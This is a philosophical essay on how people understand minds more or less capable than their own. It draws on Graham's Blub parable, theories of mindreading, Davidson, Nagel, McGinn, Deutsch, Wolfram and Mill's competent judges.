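# Understanding minds of greater or lesser capacity than one's own

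## What it means to understand a mind above or below one's own

People judge what others know, want and can do largely by using their own minds as a guide. This works best between peers, whose abilities on the matter in question are about equal. It works less well for judging downward, which means assessing a mind less capable on that matter, as when a teacher guesses what a beginner will find hard. It also works less well for judging upward, which means assessing a more capable mind, as when a beginner tries to tell a good teacher from a brilliant one. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied both, and people now also have to judge upward when they assess AI systems that outdo them at some tasks.

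In a well-known illustration from programming, Graham (2001), in *Beating the Averages*, imagined a programmer who uses Blub, a made-up language of middling power. When he looks at a weaker language, he can tell it is weaker because it lacks some feature he uses every day, and he wonders how anyone gets anything done without it. When he looks at a stronger language, he doesn't realise it is stronger. He thinks it is probably about as powerful as Blub, with a lot of weird extra features he has never needed. Users of the stronger language see Blub the way he sees weaker languages, because it lacks features they rely on.

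A judge can see what a weaker mind lacks by comparing it with his own abilities. The same comparison fails with a stronger mind because it leaves out whatever that mind has and he lacks, so he overlooks those abilities or treats them as oddities. Graham had been in this position himself. As a schoolboy he programmed in Basic, which at the time did not support recursion (letting a procedure call itself). He thought in Basic and was good at it, and he never missed recursion.

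Blub is a parable, and Graham uses it to promote Lisp, the language in which he built his company Viaweb, which he ranks as the most powerful. He concludes that only people who know the most powerful language can see all the differences in power between languages, but a devotee of any strange language could claim the same. Some strange languages are not more powerful, and the Blub programmer can't tell which ones by looking at them.

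Still, Graham's story shows two ways to get evidence that Lisp is powerful without understanding it. The first is to see how well the software works. Viaweb's customers, who used it to build online shops, did not care what language it ran on, but they noticed that it worked well, and their number grew from about 70 shops at the end of 1996 to 1,070 when Yahoo bought the company in mid-1998. The second is an argument that Graham addresses to the Blub programmer. About 20 to 25 per cent of the code in Viaweb's editor consisted of macros, which are programs that write programs. Macros are harder to write than ordinary functions, and Lisp programmers consider it bad style to use them needlessly. Someone who doesn't know what a macro is for can still ask why a tiny company in a hurry would have written so many.

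### How people understand their peers

Philosophers use the word "mindreading" for the everyday ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Two accounts of it have dominated the debate. The first, theory-theory, holds that people apply a body of mostly unspoken laws about how mental states fit together and lead to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), defenders of this account think that mindreading is mainly for prediction and explanation, and that people do it much as scientists infer hidden causes. One such law would be that, other things being equal, a person who wants something and believes that a certain act will get it will do that act. If Anna wants a newspaper and believes that the corner shop sells one, someone applying the law would predict that she will go to the shop.

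Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the rival account, simulation theory, in separate 1986 articles. On their view, a person needs no such law because he can use his own decision-making mechanism. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines being in her place with her aims, decides what to do, and attributes that decision to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the contrast with a comparison by Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols. An engineer who wants to know how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather can calculate it from aerodynamics, or can build a model and test it. Simulation is like the second method, with the person's own mind serving as the model.

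A model is only useful if it resembles the thing it stands for. Daniel Dennett made a version of this point in 1987. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks himself what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that simulating a radically different system does require a theory of it, but that people are similar enough in the relevant ways for one person to simulate another just by running a similar process in himself. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must at least believe that people are alike, which is already a piece of theory. One answer is that the likeness has to exist, but nobody has to believe in it.

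That answer may well save simulation theory, but it raises a problem for judging minds unlike one's own. If simulation works without any belief that the two minds are similar, the judge gets no sign from the process when they aren't. His mind will produce a decision for the opponent whether or not she thinks as he does.

According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation, people solve the other person's problem themselves and then adjust for evident disparities, such as a difference in skill level. This adjustment is much easier to describe when the other person is less skilled. A strong chess player simulating a beginner has to leave out the moves a beginner would not see. This takes effort because he has to suppress what he knows, and simulation theorists predict that people will often fail at it. A weak player simulating a master would have to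 add moves he is unable to find. He can spend more time on the problem, but after that he has to rely on general knowledge, for instance that masters seldom leave a piece undefended. People therefore reach the limits of simulation sooner when judging someone more skilled, and have to rely more on theory.

Many philosophers now think that people use both methods. Spaulding's *Mind Misreading* reviews evidence from social psychology that people in a hurry project their own thoughts onto those who seem similar to them and use stereotypes for those who seem different. Either shortcut can work, but people often judge similarity by superficial traits such as age or nationality, and they rate their own accuracy well above what tests show.

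The psychologist Nicholas Epley writes in Nautilus that the less people know about a mind, the more they fill in the gaps from their own. His extreme case is God, the most exalted mind people try to read and one they cannot survey. Epley and his colleagues had people reason about God's beliefs and about their own, and could not tell the two apart by overall neural activity. This seems to conflict with Spaulding's account, in which people stop projecting once a mind strikes them as different. The two may be compatible because a stereotype requires a familiar group to which the target belongs. When a mind belongs to no such group, people have little to go on but their own minds, and this is also when there is least reason to trust simulation.

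### Five things that "understanding a mind" can mean

So far "understanding" has covered several different achievements, and a gap in ability does not affect them all in the same way.

One kind of understanding is gauging a mind's level, that is, knowing roughly how capable it is. Customers of Viaweb, which made software for building online shops, could do this from results alone. Without results, it is hard to gauge a mind more capable than one's own. In *The Level Above Mine*, on Read the Sequences, the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that, in general, people can't discriminate between levels too far above their own. He recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that everything more than about one standard deviation above the judge may start to blur together, though he calls the figure a wild guess. The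 problem is worst in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a cognitive island, a field in which it takes an expert to evaluate an expert. Outsiders to such a field have no test of expertise that they can apply themselves, and the field has no link to another field where such a test exists. Viaweb's field was not a cognitive island, since anyone could see whether a shop worked.

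Predicting what a mind will do is different from understanding it. A club player who has gauged a grandmaster's level can be nearly certain that she will beat him, yet be unable to predict any of her moves. Prediction also does not require understanding a person's reasons. In Heal's example, a man has taken a drug. To predict his state of mind, an observer needs information about the drug's effects, and imagining himself in the man's place won't help.

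Following a mind's reasons means seeing why a thought or action made sense to the one who had it. Heal thinks this is the proper use of simulation. If someone wants sushi and believes she can order it by calling a certain restaurant, anyone can see why she calls. Heal sees no reason to expect simulation to work when the connection between two mental states is not rationally intelligible. This condition creates different problems for understanding lesser and greater minds. A beginner's wrong answer may come from a slip of memory with no reason behind it, and a teacher who insists on finding a reason will end up inventing one. A master's move may have an excellent reason that an onlooker can't see, so to him it looks just like a move with no reason. The master can often help by explaining the reason, because an argument is usually easier to follow than to find.

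Explanation helps less when the judge lacks the concepts needed to understand the reasons. On the standard version of theory-theory, a mindreader has to represent what another person's belief is about as well as the fact that she has it, and he can't do that without the relevant concepts. Graham declined to print an example of a powerful macro for this reason. It would have looked like gibberish to a reader who didn't know Lisp, and his own textbook needed 160 pages to reach macros.

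A more capable judge may not have the concepts of a less capable mind either. Alison Gopnik and other psychologists who liken children to scientists argue that each child constructs the concept of belief for itself and usually adds the idea of a false belief at around age four. If they are right, an adult who describes a three-year-old's thoughts in adult terms may be using concepts the child has not yet formed.

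The last sense is knowing what another mind's experience is like. It is unclear that a gap in ability matters much here. A grandmaster's toothache presumably feels like anyone else's, and two players of equal strength may feel differently about losing. It seems to matter more whether the judge can have a similar experience. Some evidence for this comes from Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation, patients who have difficulty experiencing disgust also have difficulty recognising it in other people's faces, even though they still know what disgust is. They recognise it normally from other visual cues, which suggests that knowledge can partly substitute for shared experience. The disease also does other damage, so the link between the two deficits is only suggestive.

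### Four ways to be wrong

Someone judging another mind can over-attribute, by crediting it with an ability, thought or experience it lacks, or under-attribute, by denying it one it has. They can make either mistake about a mind of greater or lesser capacity than their own.

Readers sometimes overestimate philosophers they find difficult. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, observes that people often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", and he argues that this admiration can reinforce itself as it spreads through a population. The Blub programmer makes the opposite mistake. So does a listener who assumes that an elderly woman knows less than he does about a subject she has mastered. Spaulding notes that people spontaneously associate elderly women with warmth and incompetence, and concludes more generally that people are likely to mistake moderately superior outsiders for inferiors.

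The guru's reader and the Blub programmer have both met something they can't make sense of, but the reader concludes that it is deep and the programmer that it is clutter. The reason seems to be that the reader already trusts the guru's authority, while nobody has told the programmer to revere Lisp. If so, a judge's verdict on a mind far above his own may depend more on its reputation than on anything he has observed.

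Experts often over-attribute downward when they give instructions, because they assume that others know what they know. Psychologists call this tendency the curse of knowledge. In one experiment that Epley describes in Nautilus, experienced mobile phone users predicted that novices would need an average of 13 minutes to learn to use a new phone, but novices actually needed 32. Parents under-attribute downward when they discuss a surprise party in front of a toddler who barely speaks, assuming that the child understands none of it.

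Two of these mistakes have their own names when the other mind is not human. Anthropomorphism is over-attribution that comes from reading human traits into that mind. Anthropocentric bias is under-attribution that comes from treating the human way of doing something as the only real way.

### Competence and performance

Calling any of these judgments a mistake assumes that someone knows what the other mind can really do. A judge observes performance, which is what a mind does on a given test under given conditions, but usually wants to know about competence, the underlying ability. Performance can fall below competence when a person is tired or confused, and it can exceed competence when a person makes lucky guesses.

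Research on young children shows how hard it can be to get from one to the other. In a classic experiment, a child watches a doll, Sally, put her ball in a basket and leave. Another doll moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds correctly say the basket, but three-year-olds don't. For years, most psychologists took this to mean that younger children could not attribute false beliefs to anyone.

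In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon gave fifteen-month-old infants a nonverbal version of the false-belief test. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, in some cases without the actor noticing. Infants look longer at events they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the actor reached for a box other than the one where she had reason to think the toy was. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants can already recognize false beliefs at fifteen months. On that reading, the older test had led psychologists to under-attribute, perhaps because it also requires a child to understand a question and hold back the obvious answer. Goldman and Lucy Jordan accept the looking times but think that infants merely imagine the world from the actor's point of view and form no judgment about her beliefs. If so, Onishi and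 Baillargeon over-attribute.

Even where performance is a fair guide to competence, it shows competence only at something in particular. There are good reasons to doubt that a single ranking covers all abilities, though talk of minds "above" and "below" suggests one. Graham concedes in a note that his range of languages may not be a single line, and says that his argument needs only a partial order, in which some languages rank above others and some pairs may have no ranking. Yudkowsky in Read the Sequences considers the same possibility when a friend names the mathematician John Conway as substantially more intelligent than he is. He suggests that Conway's brain may have been specialised in a different direction, and that Conway would then have done less well at AI research, but admits that Conway may simply have been better along every dimension.

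Being better at one task can even make a person worse at another. Epley asks his readers to count the letter f in a short sentence that contains six. Most people find three, because a fluent reader hears the f in "of" as a v and passes over it. First-graders are more likely than fifth-graders to find all six.

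## Philosophical arguments on thoughts beyond our reach

A judge who lacks the concepts behind another mind's reasons can sometimes learn them, as Graham's readers could have by studying Lisp. Philosophers have asked whether there are thoughts that no human could ever have, and whether people could find out that such thoughts exist.

A fact can be beyond human thought in practice or in principle. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10^24 grains, nobody will live long enough to think that fact through, though anyone can think each part of it. Hofweber calls facts like this de facto ineffable. A completely ineffable fact would be one that people could not represent in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory. He imagines aliens who can think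 a fact and have mastered a human language. If they still could not communicate it to people, however much help they gave, the fact is beyond people in principle. Most of the philosophical dispute is about completely ineffable facts.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel opposed the view that whatever exists must be something people could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) calls this view the conceivability thesis. The thesis rules out only things that people could never conceive without a dramatic improvement in their faculties. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of it falling, but snow still counts as conceivable for him because he could learn to.

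Nagel compares ordinary adults with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. Adults can conceive of things that such people never will. Other beings might be similarly far above ordinary adults and conceive of things that adults never will. Hofweber makes the same argument with a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. He adds that the superior beings don't have to exist. If they would be right to say that a fact is beyond us, it is beyond us even if no one is there to say so.

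The argument needs three premises:

1. Some minds cannot grasp certain truths because of how they are built, and more schooling would not help.
2. Those truths hold anyway.
3. Nothing guarantees that ordinary adults are free of limits of the same kind.

The second premise is hard to deny, since electricity behaved as it does long before anyone wrote down its equations. The first is less secure than it looks. A reader's question on AskPhilosophers, *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, takes up Nagel's remark that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. The reader replies that nine-year-olds are very smart and may just lack time and information. Nagel's example assumes that someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever and went on learning would never understand the equations, but that is a factual question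 about brains. The honeybee example avoids this difficulty, because nobody expects a honeybee to master Greek public finance by studying longer. But as Hofweber concedes, a honeybee may not have thoughts with true or false contents at all, so it is a poor model of a thinker who can think some things and not others.

Even if we grant all three premises, Nagel has shown only that there might be truths beyond us. Simon Saunders, a philosopher of physics at Oxford, says in IAI's *Thinking Without Limits* that the comparison with animals is perhaps the best argument that some things are unknowable, though he fears there are no good arguments for this.

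Nagel's opponents reply that to talk about what is inconceivable, a person must use very general ideas, such as existence or truth, and that these reach no further than his more specific ideas of what kinds of things there can be. A person with a permanent mental age of nine could argue the same way, and he would be wrong. Edward thinks this only shows why the opponents' view is hard to believe. It doesn't address their reasons for holding that view, and Donald Davidson, the one opponent Nagel quotes while making his case, had reasons for his.

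### Davidson on interpretation

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against the idea that two groups could think so differently that neither could translate the other. Davidson was not writing about more capable minds, but if he is right, it is doubtful that anyone could identify a thinker whose thoughts were wholly beyond interpretation.

Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows only which sentences a stranger accepts as true. If he knew either what she believes or what her words mean, he could work out the other, but he knows neither. Davidson argues that the interpreter can only start by assuming that the two of them agree about most things, and by matching her sentences with circumstances in which he himself thinks they would be true. Davidson calls this charity. Once the interpreter has established enough agreement, he can begin to attribute mistakes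 to her.

People reinterpret each other's words all the time without noticing. A ketch and a yawl are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails by and a friend with good eyes and a clear view says "Look at that handsome yawl", Davidson thinks she is more likely to be using the word differently than to have misjudged the position of the mast.

His case against wholly alien minds can be put in four steps:

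1. An interpreter has reason to credit a creature with complex beliefs only if he can say what many of them are.
2. He can say what they are only if he can translate what the creature says.
3. He can translate it only by finding the creature right, by his own lights, about most things.
4. So he can never have reason to judge that a thinker's beliefs or concepts are radically different from his own.

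Davidson objects to describing an alien way of thinking as largely true but untranslatable. He argues that nobody understands truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For each sentence of the language, the theory must entail a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s into the theorist's own language. For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", p is "snow is white". If a sentence can't be translated, the theorist has nothing to put in place of p.

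*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a page of notes from Georgetown University, suggests the objection that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does speak one. The objection seems sound, since a creature might be thinking even though no human could ever tell. But it doesn't refute the fourth step, which is the one that matters to a judge, who can only go by what he has reason to believe.

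The philosopher Adam Morton, in The Philosophers' Magazine, also argues against the fourth step. In his example, a five-year-old knows that Morton understands things she can't. Morton knows the same about some genius, and the genius knows that a person Morton would regard as insane is making sense. It is easier to recognise that someone is crediting another person with a thought than to understand the thought. The child can therefore learn, through the chain, that the apparently insane person is thinking, without any idea what he thinks.

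Davidson had considered a similar chain, in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replied that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating, and that we would soon wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly. This reply works better against the Saturnian case than against Morton's. The child shares a language with the adults around her and has checked their word on thousands of ordinary matters, so she has little reason to think she has misheard "that man is making sense". But her evidence gets weaker with every link, because she can't check the genius for herself. She also learns only that the man is thinking, which might help her gauge his level but not follow his reasons.

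Davidson also allows for partial failures of translation, which he says are clear enough when they are local and most of the translation succeeds. With a grandmaster or a great mathematician, translation fails only locally, since everyone understands most of what they say. His argument therefore does not rule out recognising a more capable mind that is familiar in most respects and baffling in a few.

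Charity does, however, create a problem for interpreting a more capable speaker. *Conceptual schemes* (Lepore, 1998) summarises the method as forcing any successful interpreter to conclude that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like his own. Suppose that in the boating example the friend is the better sailor, and the interpreter has mixed up the two kinds of boat. He will reason as before and conclude that she uses the word oddly, when she is right. Between peers, the interpreter will be the one who is wrong in about half of such disagreements. The more capable the speaker is, the more often he will be wrong, and the more often he will mistake a correction for a quirk of speech.

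### Having every concept and still not following

Edward defends Davidson with the example of a child who knows how to play chess and is watching a game. One player resigns, and the child asks why. The players say the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. After some tests, they find that the child will only ever be able to follow simpler cases. In a later note by Edward, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a checkmate in two moves, but the explanations of a checkmate in four are too long.

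The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, and the explanation uses no other concepts. A mind can therefore have every concept that an explanation requires and still be unable to understand it. This lets Davidson consistently hold that every truth in any language has a translation into ours, and also accept that we would be unable to understand some of the translations. So a judge can fail to follow a more capable mind in two different ways. The judge may lack a concept, like a reader who doesn't know Lisp and needs to be taught what a macro is. Or the judge may have the concepts and still be unable to follow the explanation, like the child. Teaching the child more concepts might not help, but writing out every line of play might. A real child could perhaps confirm in this way that each defence loses, and so know that the checkmate is there without grasping the plan. Mathematicians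 are sometimes in a similar position with long proofs, which they accept before they understand them.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, reaches a similar conclusion about language in general. The philosopher Matti Eklund proposed in 2024 that reality might have features that only a language built quite differently from human ones could properly present. Richardson replies that human speakers can piggyback on those who speak such a language. Someone who hears angels use the word "flurg" can declare that his own word F refers to whatever they refer to by it, if anything. People talk about Socrates in much the same way, by relying on others who could refer to him. Eklund objects that F would not represent the thing in the same way as "flurg" does, so Richardson adds further stipulations, such as that F preserves whatever matters in the logical form of "flurg". He admits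 that these may be hard or even impossible to carry out in practice.

Someone who uses F can know that an angel's sentence has a certain meaning, which Richardson calls indirect understanding. But he may still be unable to think the thought itself on hearing the sentence, the way the angels do. Richardson proposes to call a language alien when understanding it directly takes mental resources that human languages don't use.

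Hofweber worries that piggybacking rules out ineffable truths too easily. If aliens supplied a name for each truth, people could say of each named truth that it is true, and nothing would be ineffable. He calls this too shallow a victory and looks for the real limit in the structure of thoughts. For example, people can think that one thing happened because another did. A mind with nothing like "because" could have a name for every object and property and still be unable to think this. People may likewise lack other connections of this sort, and a list of names would not supply them.

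### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known account of limits on what a mind can grasp in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), which defined cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys may grasp properties that rats cannot, and people may grasp properties that monkeys cannot, such as being an electron. A property is no less real because some minds are closed to it.

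Closure differs from difficulty. According to Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism*, McGinn thinks language is objectively more complex than pain or seeing red, and requires a more complex brain, yet people find it easier to understand. On this view, closure depends on the fit between a problem and a kind of mind. Two minds could then each be closed to something the other grasps easily.

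McGinn's main example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it gives rise to experience, but he argues that people can't grasp that property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he doesn't think that studying the brain will reveal this either. He also points out that a complete theory would have to explain what a bat's experience is like, which people seem unable to understand.

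McGinn admits that a long history of failure to solve a problem only suggests that it is beyond us, and his own historical example gives reason for caution. John Locke thought that people could never have a true science of matter because perception limits their ideas of it too much. McGinn grants that Locke now looks wrong, since physicists formed concepts of things that nobody can perceive. Locke evidently didn't know every way in which human beings can form concepts, and someone would need to know that to establish that a problem is beyond us.

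McGinn thinks people might notice that they were closed to something. He imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could not conceive of atoms, but it might sense that something needed explaining, and it would be permanently puzzled by the physical world.

If there were ineffable facts, which humans cannot represent in thought, Hofweber expects that we would notice very little. He imagines integers that can think, and that can add, subtract and multiply. Every sum, difference and product of integers is another integer, so it would seem obvious to them that only integers exist, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two of them. If they could divide, they would quickly discover fractions. Human thought may be closed off in the same way. People who can represent an event can generally represent its cause too, so causes and explanations never lead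 them to anything they can't represent. On this hypothesis, people can rely on their answers to local questions, such as why the sky is blue, but may well be wrong about reality as a whole, for instance about whether everything is material. Hofweber goes on to argue that the case for ineffable facts rests on a hidden assumption that may be false, in which case there may be no ineffable facts.

Morton's comparison with puppies helps to explain how McGinn and Hofweber could both be right. A creature has to distinguish two possibilities before it can wonder which is the case. An orphaned week-old puppy fed cow's milk from a bottle isn't puzzled, because he can't tell the bottle from a teat. At six months he will hunt through the grass for a lost ball, because he can distinguish a ball's presence from its absence. McGinn's puzzled minds can distinguish the possibilities but can't find the answer,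 while Hofweber's integers can't even distinguish them. So a judge who finds nothing puzzling in what a more capable mind does can't be sure he has understood it.

### Wolpert's induction from other species

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) makes a statistical argument that he calls crude. He observes that every other species that has ever lived lacked some of the abilities needed to understand reality fully, since each failed to understand things that human science contains. Only our own case is unknown, so he applies Laplace's law of succession, a rule for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones, and concludes that humans are overwhelmingly likely to lack some of these abilities too.

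The rule is easy to derive. Let p be the unknown chance that a species is deficient, and suppose that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that n species in a row are deficient is then the average of p^n over all those values, which is 1/(n+1). The chance that n+1 in a row are deficient is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next species is deficient, given that the first n were:

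(n+1)/(n+2)

After one deficient species the figure is 2/3. After a billion, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

That number depends on treating each species as a separate trial, like a fresh toss of the same coin. But species are related, and thousands of kinds of beetle have much the same nervous system because they inherited it from common ancestors. If only vertebrates, insects and octopuses counted as separate trials, n would be 3 and the rule would give 4/5. Even that would be too high, because these three groups also share a common ancestor.

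A more serious difficulty is that other species are a bad guide to humans. No other species writes, so the same rule would make it almost certain that humans don't write either. Nobody would accept that, because of what else we know about humans. Wolpert's evidence has the same problem. He counts other species as deficient because they can't understand human science, a test humans pass by definition. Even a billion species failing that test wouldn't show how humans would do on a harder one.

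The central question is whether language and mathematics make humans a special case. Wolpert notes that human ability seems to have jumped substantially about 50,000 years ago, and he grants that no other species has built anything equivalent to our science. But he holds that human language is severely limited, and he asks whether mathematics is limited too, because people formulate it in language. Humans could also be far ahead of every other animal and still fall far short of what is possible.

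Wolpert's argument from evolution is better than the induction, which rests only on counting cases, because it gives a reason to expect limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should leave out mental abilities that don't help an animal survive. If fully understanding reality takes abilities that were no use to hunter-gatherers on the savanna, people probably lack them. But by the same reasoning, people should be unable to do particle physics, and Wolpert concedes that he can't readily explain why they can.

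### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people are limited in this way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that human beings are "universal explainers". DYEL's *Universal explainers* summarises this as the claim that any human mind with enough time and the right knowledge can understand any explanation that any other human mind can. This claim only compares people with one another, so it would not rule out Nagel's superior beings. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critique, attributes a stronger claim to Deutsch, that people can in theory grasp any computable idea, much as any general-purpose computer can run any program. If this is right, and everything in reality is computable, then nothing is in theory beyond human understanding.

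Deutsch thinks a threshold separates humans from other species, which he described in a radio interview with KERA (2011) as incapable of generating knowledge. If he is right, honeybees fall below that threshold, and there may be no higher one for aliens to be above. Wolpert's species would also be no guide to humans. But people with a permanent mental age of nine are presumably above the threshold, so Deutsch would have to say that they could understand Maxwell's equations with enough time. The reader on AskPhilosophers suspected that they could, but nobody has tested this.

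The comparison with computers has a well-known weakness, which is that a universal computer needs unlimited memory and people don't have it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that limits of quantity therefore become limits of quality, because finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch's response is that people could be augmented. They already are, to a degree, by paper and computers. But Nagel could accept this without changing his position because, as Edward reads him, a person whose faculties had improved dramatically would no longer count as one of us. It is also not clear that storage is enough. A patient clerk with a large notebook could carry out every step of a program that plays grandmaster chess and produce excellent moves without any idea why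 they were good.

Deutsch concedes that differences in speed and memory are real, and these differences matter a great deal to a judge. Even if people could in principle understand anything, an explanation that takes two hundred years to read would still be out of a judge's reach. But Deutsch's view does change the remedy. Shortening the explanation or dividing it among many people should help if the judge lacks only time and memory, but not if the judge's mind is incapable of grasping the idea.

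### Minds with larger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram tries to describe what a mind beyond ours might be like. He starts from the fact that the only way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step. Brains can cope with this because even these systems have some regularities that let a brain jump ahead. Wolfram thinks of concepts as corresponding to such regularities, and suggests that a bigger brain could hold more concepts in mind.

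Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. Wolfram wonders whether a bigger brain might use millions, and notes that today's neural networks can easily contain millions of internal patterns that look like concepts, most of which have no word in any human language. He is unsure how much this matters. Some of the patterns may be useful ideas that people have never thought of, and others may be accidents of how a network compresses its data, with no use outside one layer of that network.

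A bigger brain might also have a larger working memory. Adults can hold perhaps five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how deeply they can nest one phrase inside another and still follow the sentence. A mind that could hold many more might use only familiar words and still speak in sentences that no human could follow. A human listener would then be in the position of Edward's child.

Wolfram says that the workings of such a brain might look to us more like incomprehensible natural processes than like thought. Morton similarly worries that if other beings were as far above us as we are above ants, we might not realise that they were intelligent, or even that they were there. This would be an extreme case of under-attribution, and Davidson's interpreter could not help, because he would find nothing to translate. Wolfram is more hopeful than Morton because he thinks the general theory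 of computation already lets people say something about what larger minds could do, which might once have seemed beyond us.

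## Philosophical arguments on experience and moral standing

A test of ability can show what a mind can do, but not what its experience is like or how much that mind matters morally. People often try to answer both questions by asking how much the other mind resembles their own, which is useful for some purposes but badly misleading for others.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, holds that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats have experience, since they are mammals, and chose them because most bats perceive the world by sonar. They shriek and use the echoes to tell the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as people can by sight. No human sense works this way, and Nagel sees no reason to suppose that sonar feels like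 anything a person can imagine.

Nagel argues that people can't learn what it is like for a bat to be a bat by imagining themselves living as one. They can picture having webbed arms and very poor sight, catching insects in their mouths at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells them, at most, what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does. They have only their own experience to imagine with, and they can't reach the bat's experience by adding to their own, subtracting from it, or doing both.

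If Nagel is right, people can't imagine a simpler animal's experience by removing parts from human experience, or a superior being's by adding parts to it. It is also hard to rank the bat above or below humans, because it is less capable than a person at most things but far more capable at catching moths in the dark. People can't imagine its experience because its senses are of a different kind from theirs, and greater intelligence in the bat would not make that experience easier to imagine.

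Greater ability wouldn't help a judge understand the experience of a less capable mind either. Nagel imagines Martians, or intelligent bats, trying to form a conception of human experience. They might learn more about the human brain than people ever will. A Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event, but the structure of his mind might prevent him from ever conceiving what it is like to see it. He might then decide that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human. People know he would be wrong because they know what it is like, so Nagel thinks they shouldn't draw the same conclusion about bats. The problem can also arise between people of equal ability. Nagel says he has no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably has no access to his.

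Nagel thinks we can partly understand a bat's experience. He accepts that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, though he thinks we can't conceive of the specific character of these feelings. In a footnote he adds that blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He also proposes a new discipline, "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that beings who can't have them could understand. For example, one could tell a person born blind that orange is more like red than like blue. Nagel expects such descriptions would always leave something out.

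So resemblance largely determines how well a judge can imagine another mind's experience. Nagel also relies on resemblance for the separate question of whether the other mind has any experience. He is confident that bats do because they are mammals, and he avoided wasps and flounders because people gradually lose their faith that animals so distant from us experience anything. Relying on kinship is reasonable up to a point, since similar nervous systems probably work in similar ways. But although an animal's similarity to us is a reason to think it has experiences, we may have little evidence either way about an animal that is very unlike us. A judge who treats strangeness as proof that an animal has no experience makes the Martian's mistake. Experiments on what animals can do may not correct him if Nagel is right to doubt that having experience implies anything about behaviour.

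### Mill's competent judges

More than a century before Nagel's paper, a philosopher had claimed that in some comparisons the more capable judge knows both sides. John Stuart Mill, in *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, an extract from his *Utilitarianism* (1863), defends the view that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Critics called this a doctrine worthy only of swine. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and he proposed a test of quality:

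1. Of two pleasures, the more desirable is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
2. It is superior in quality if they would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other pleasure that their nature is capable of.
3. If the competent judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final.

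Mill thinks that people equally capable of enjoying higher and lower pleasures markedly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. He concludes that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. If the pig or the fool disagrees, he says, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

Mill's argument is convincing about the pig, which can't judge Socrates's life any more than someone who can't read can judge whether novels are dull. It is weaker about Socrates, who has never been a pig. He has eaten, slept and lain in the sun, but always as a man, so in Nagel's terms he knows at most what it would be like for him to live as a pig lives. Pigs find much of their food by smell, and a pig may get something from rooting in a wood that no human could get through smell. Mill's second condition leaves room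 for this, because his judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure that *their* nature is capable of, and a pig's nature may be capable of more. By Mill's own standard, then, Socrates isn't a competent judge of the pig's life.

Mill's argument is stronger in the case of the fool. Socrates was once a child who knew very little, and people educated late in life can remember being uneducated. But remembering a pleasure isn't the same as still being able to enjoy it, and Mill himself thinks the difference matters. Some people start out with noble enthusiasms and sink into idleness as they get older. Mill doesn't count their choice as evidence against him because he believes they had already lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which he calls "a very tender plant".

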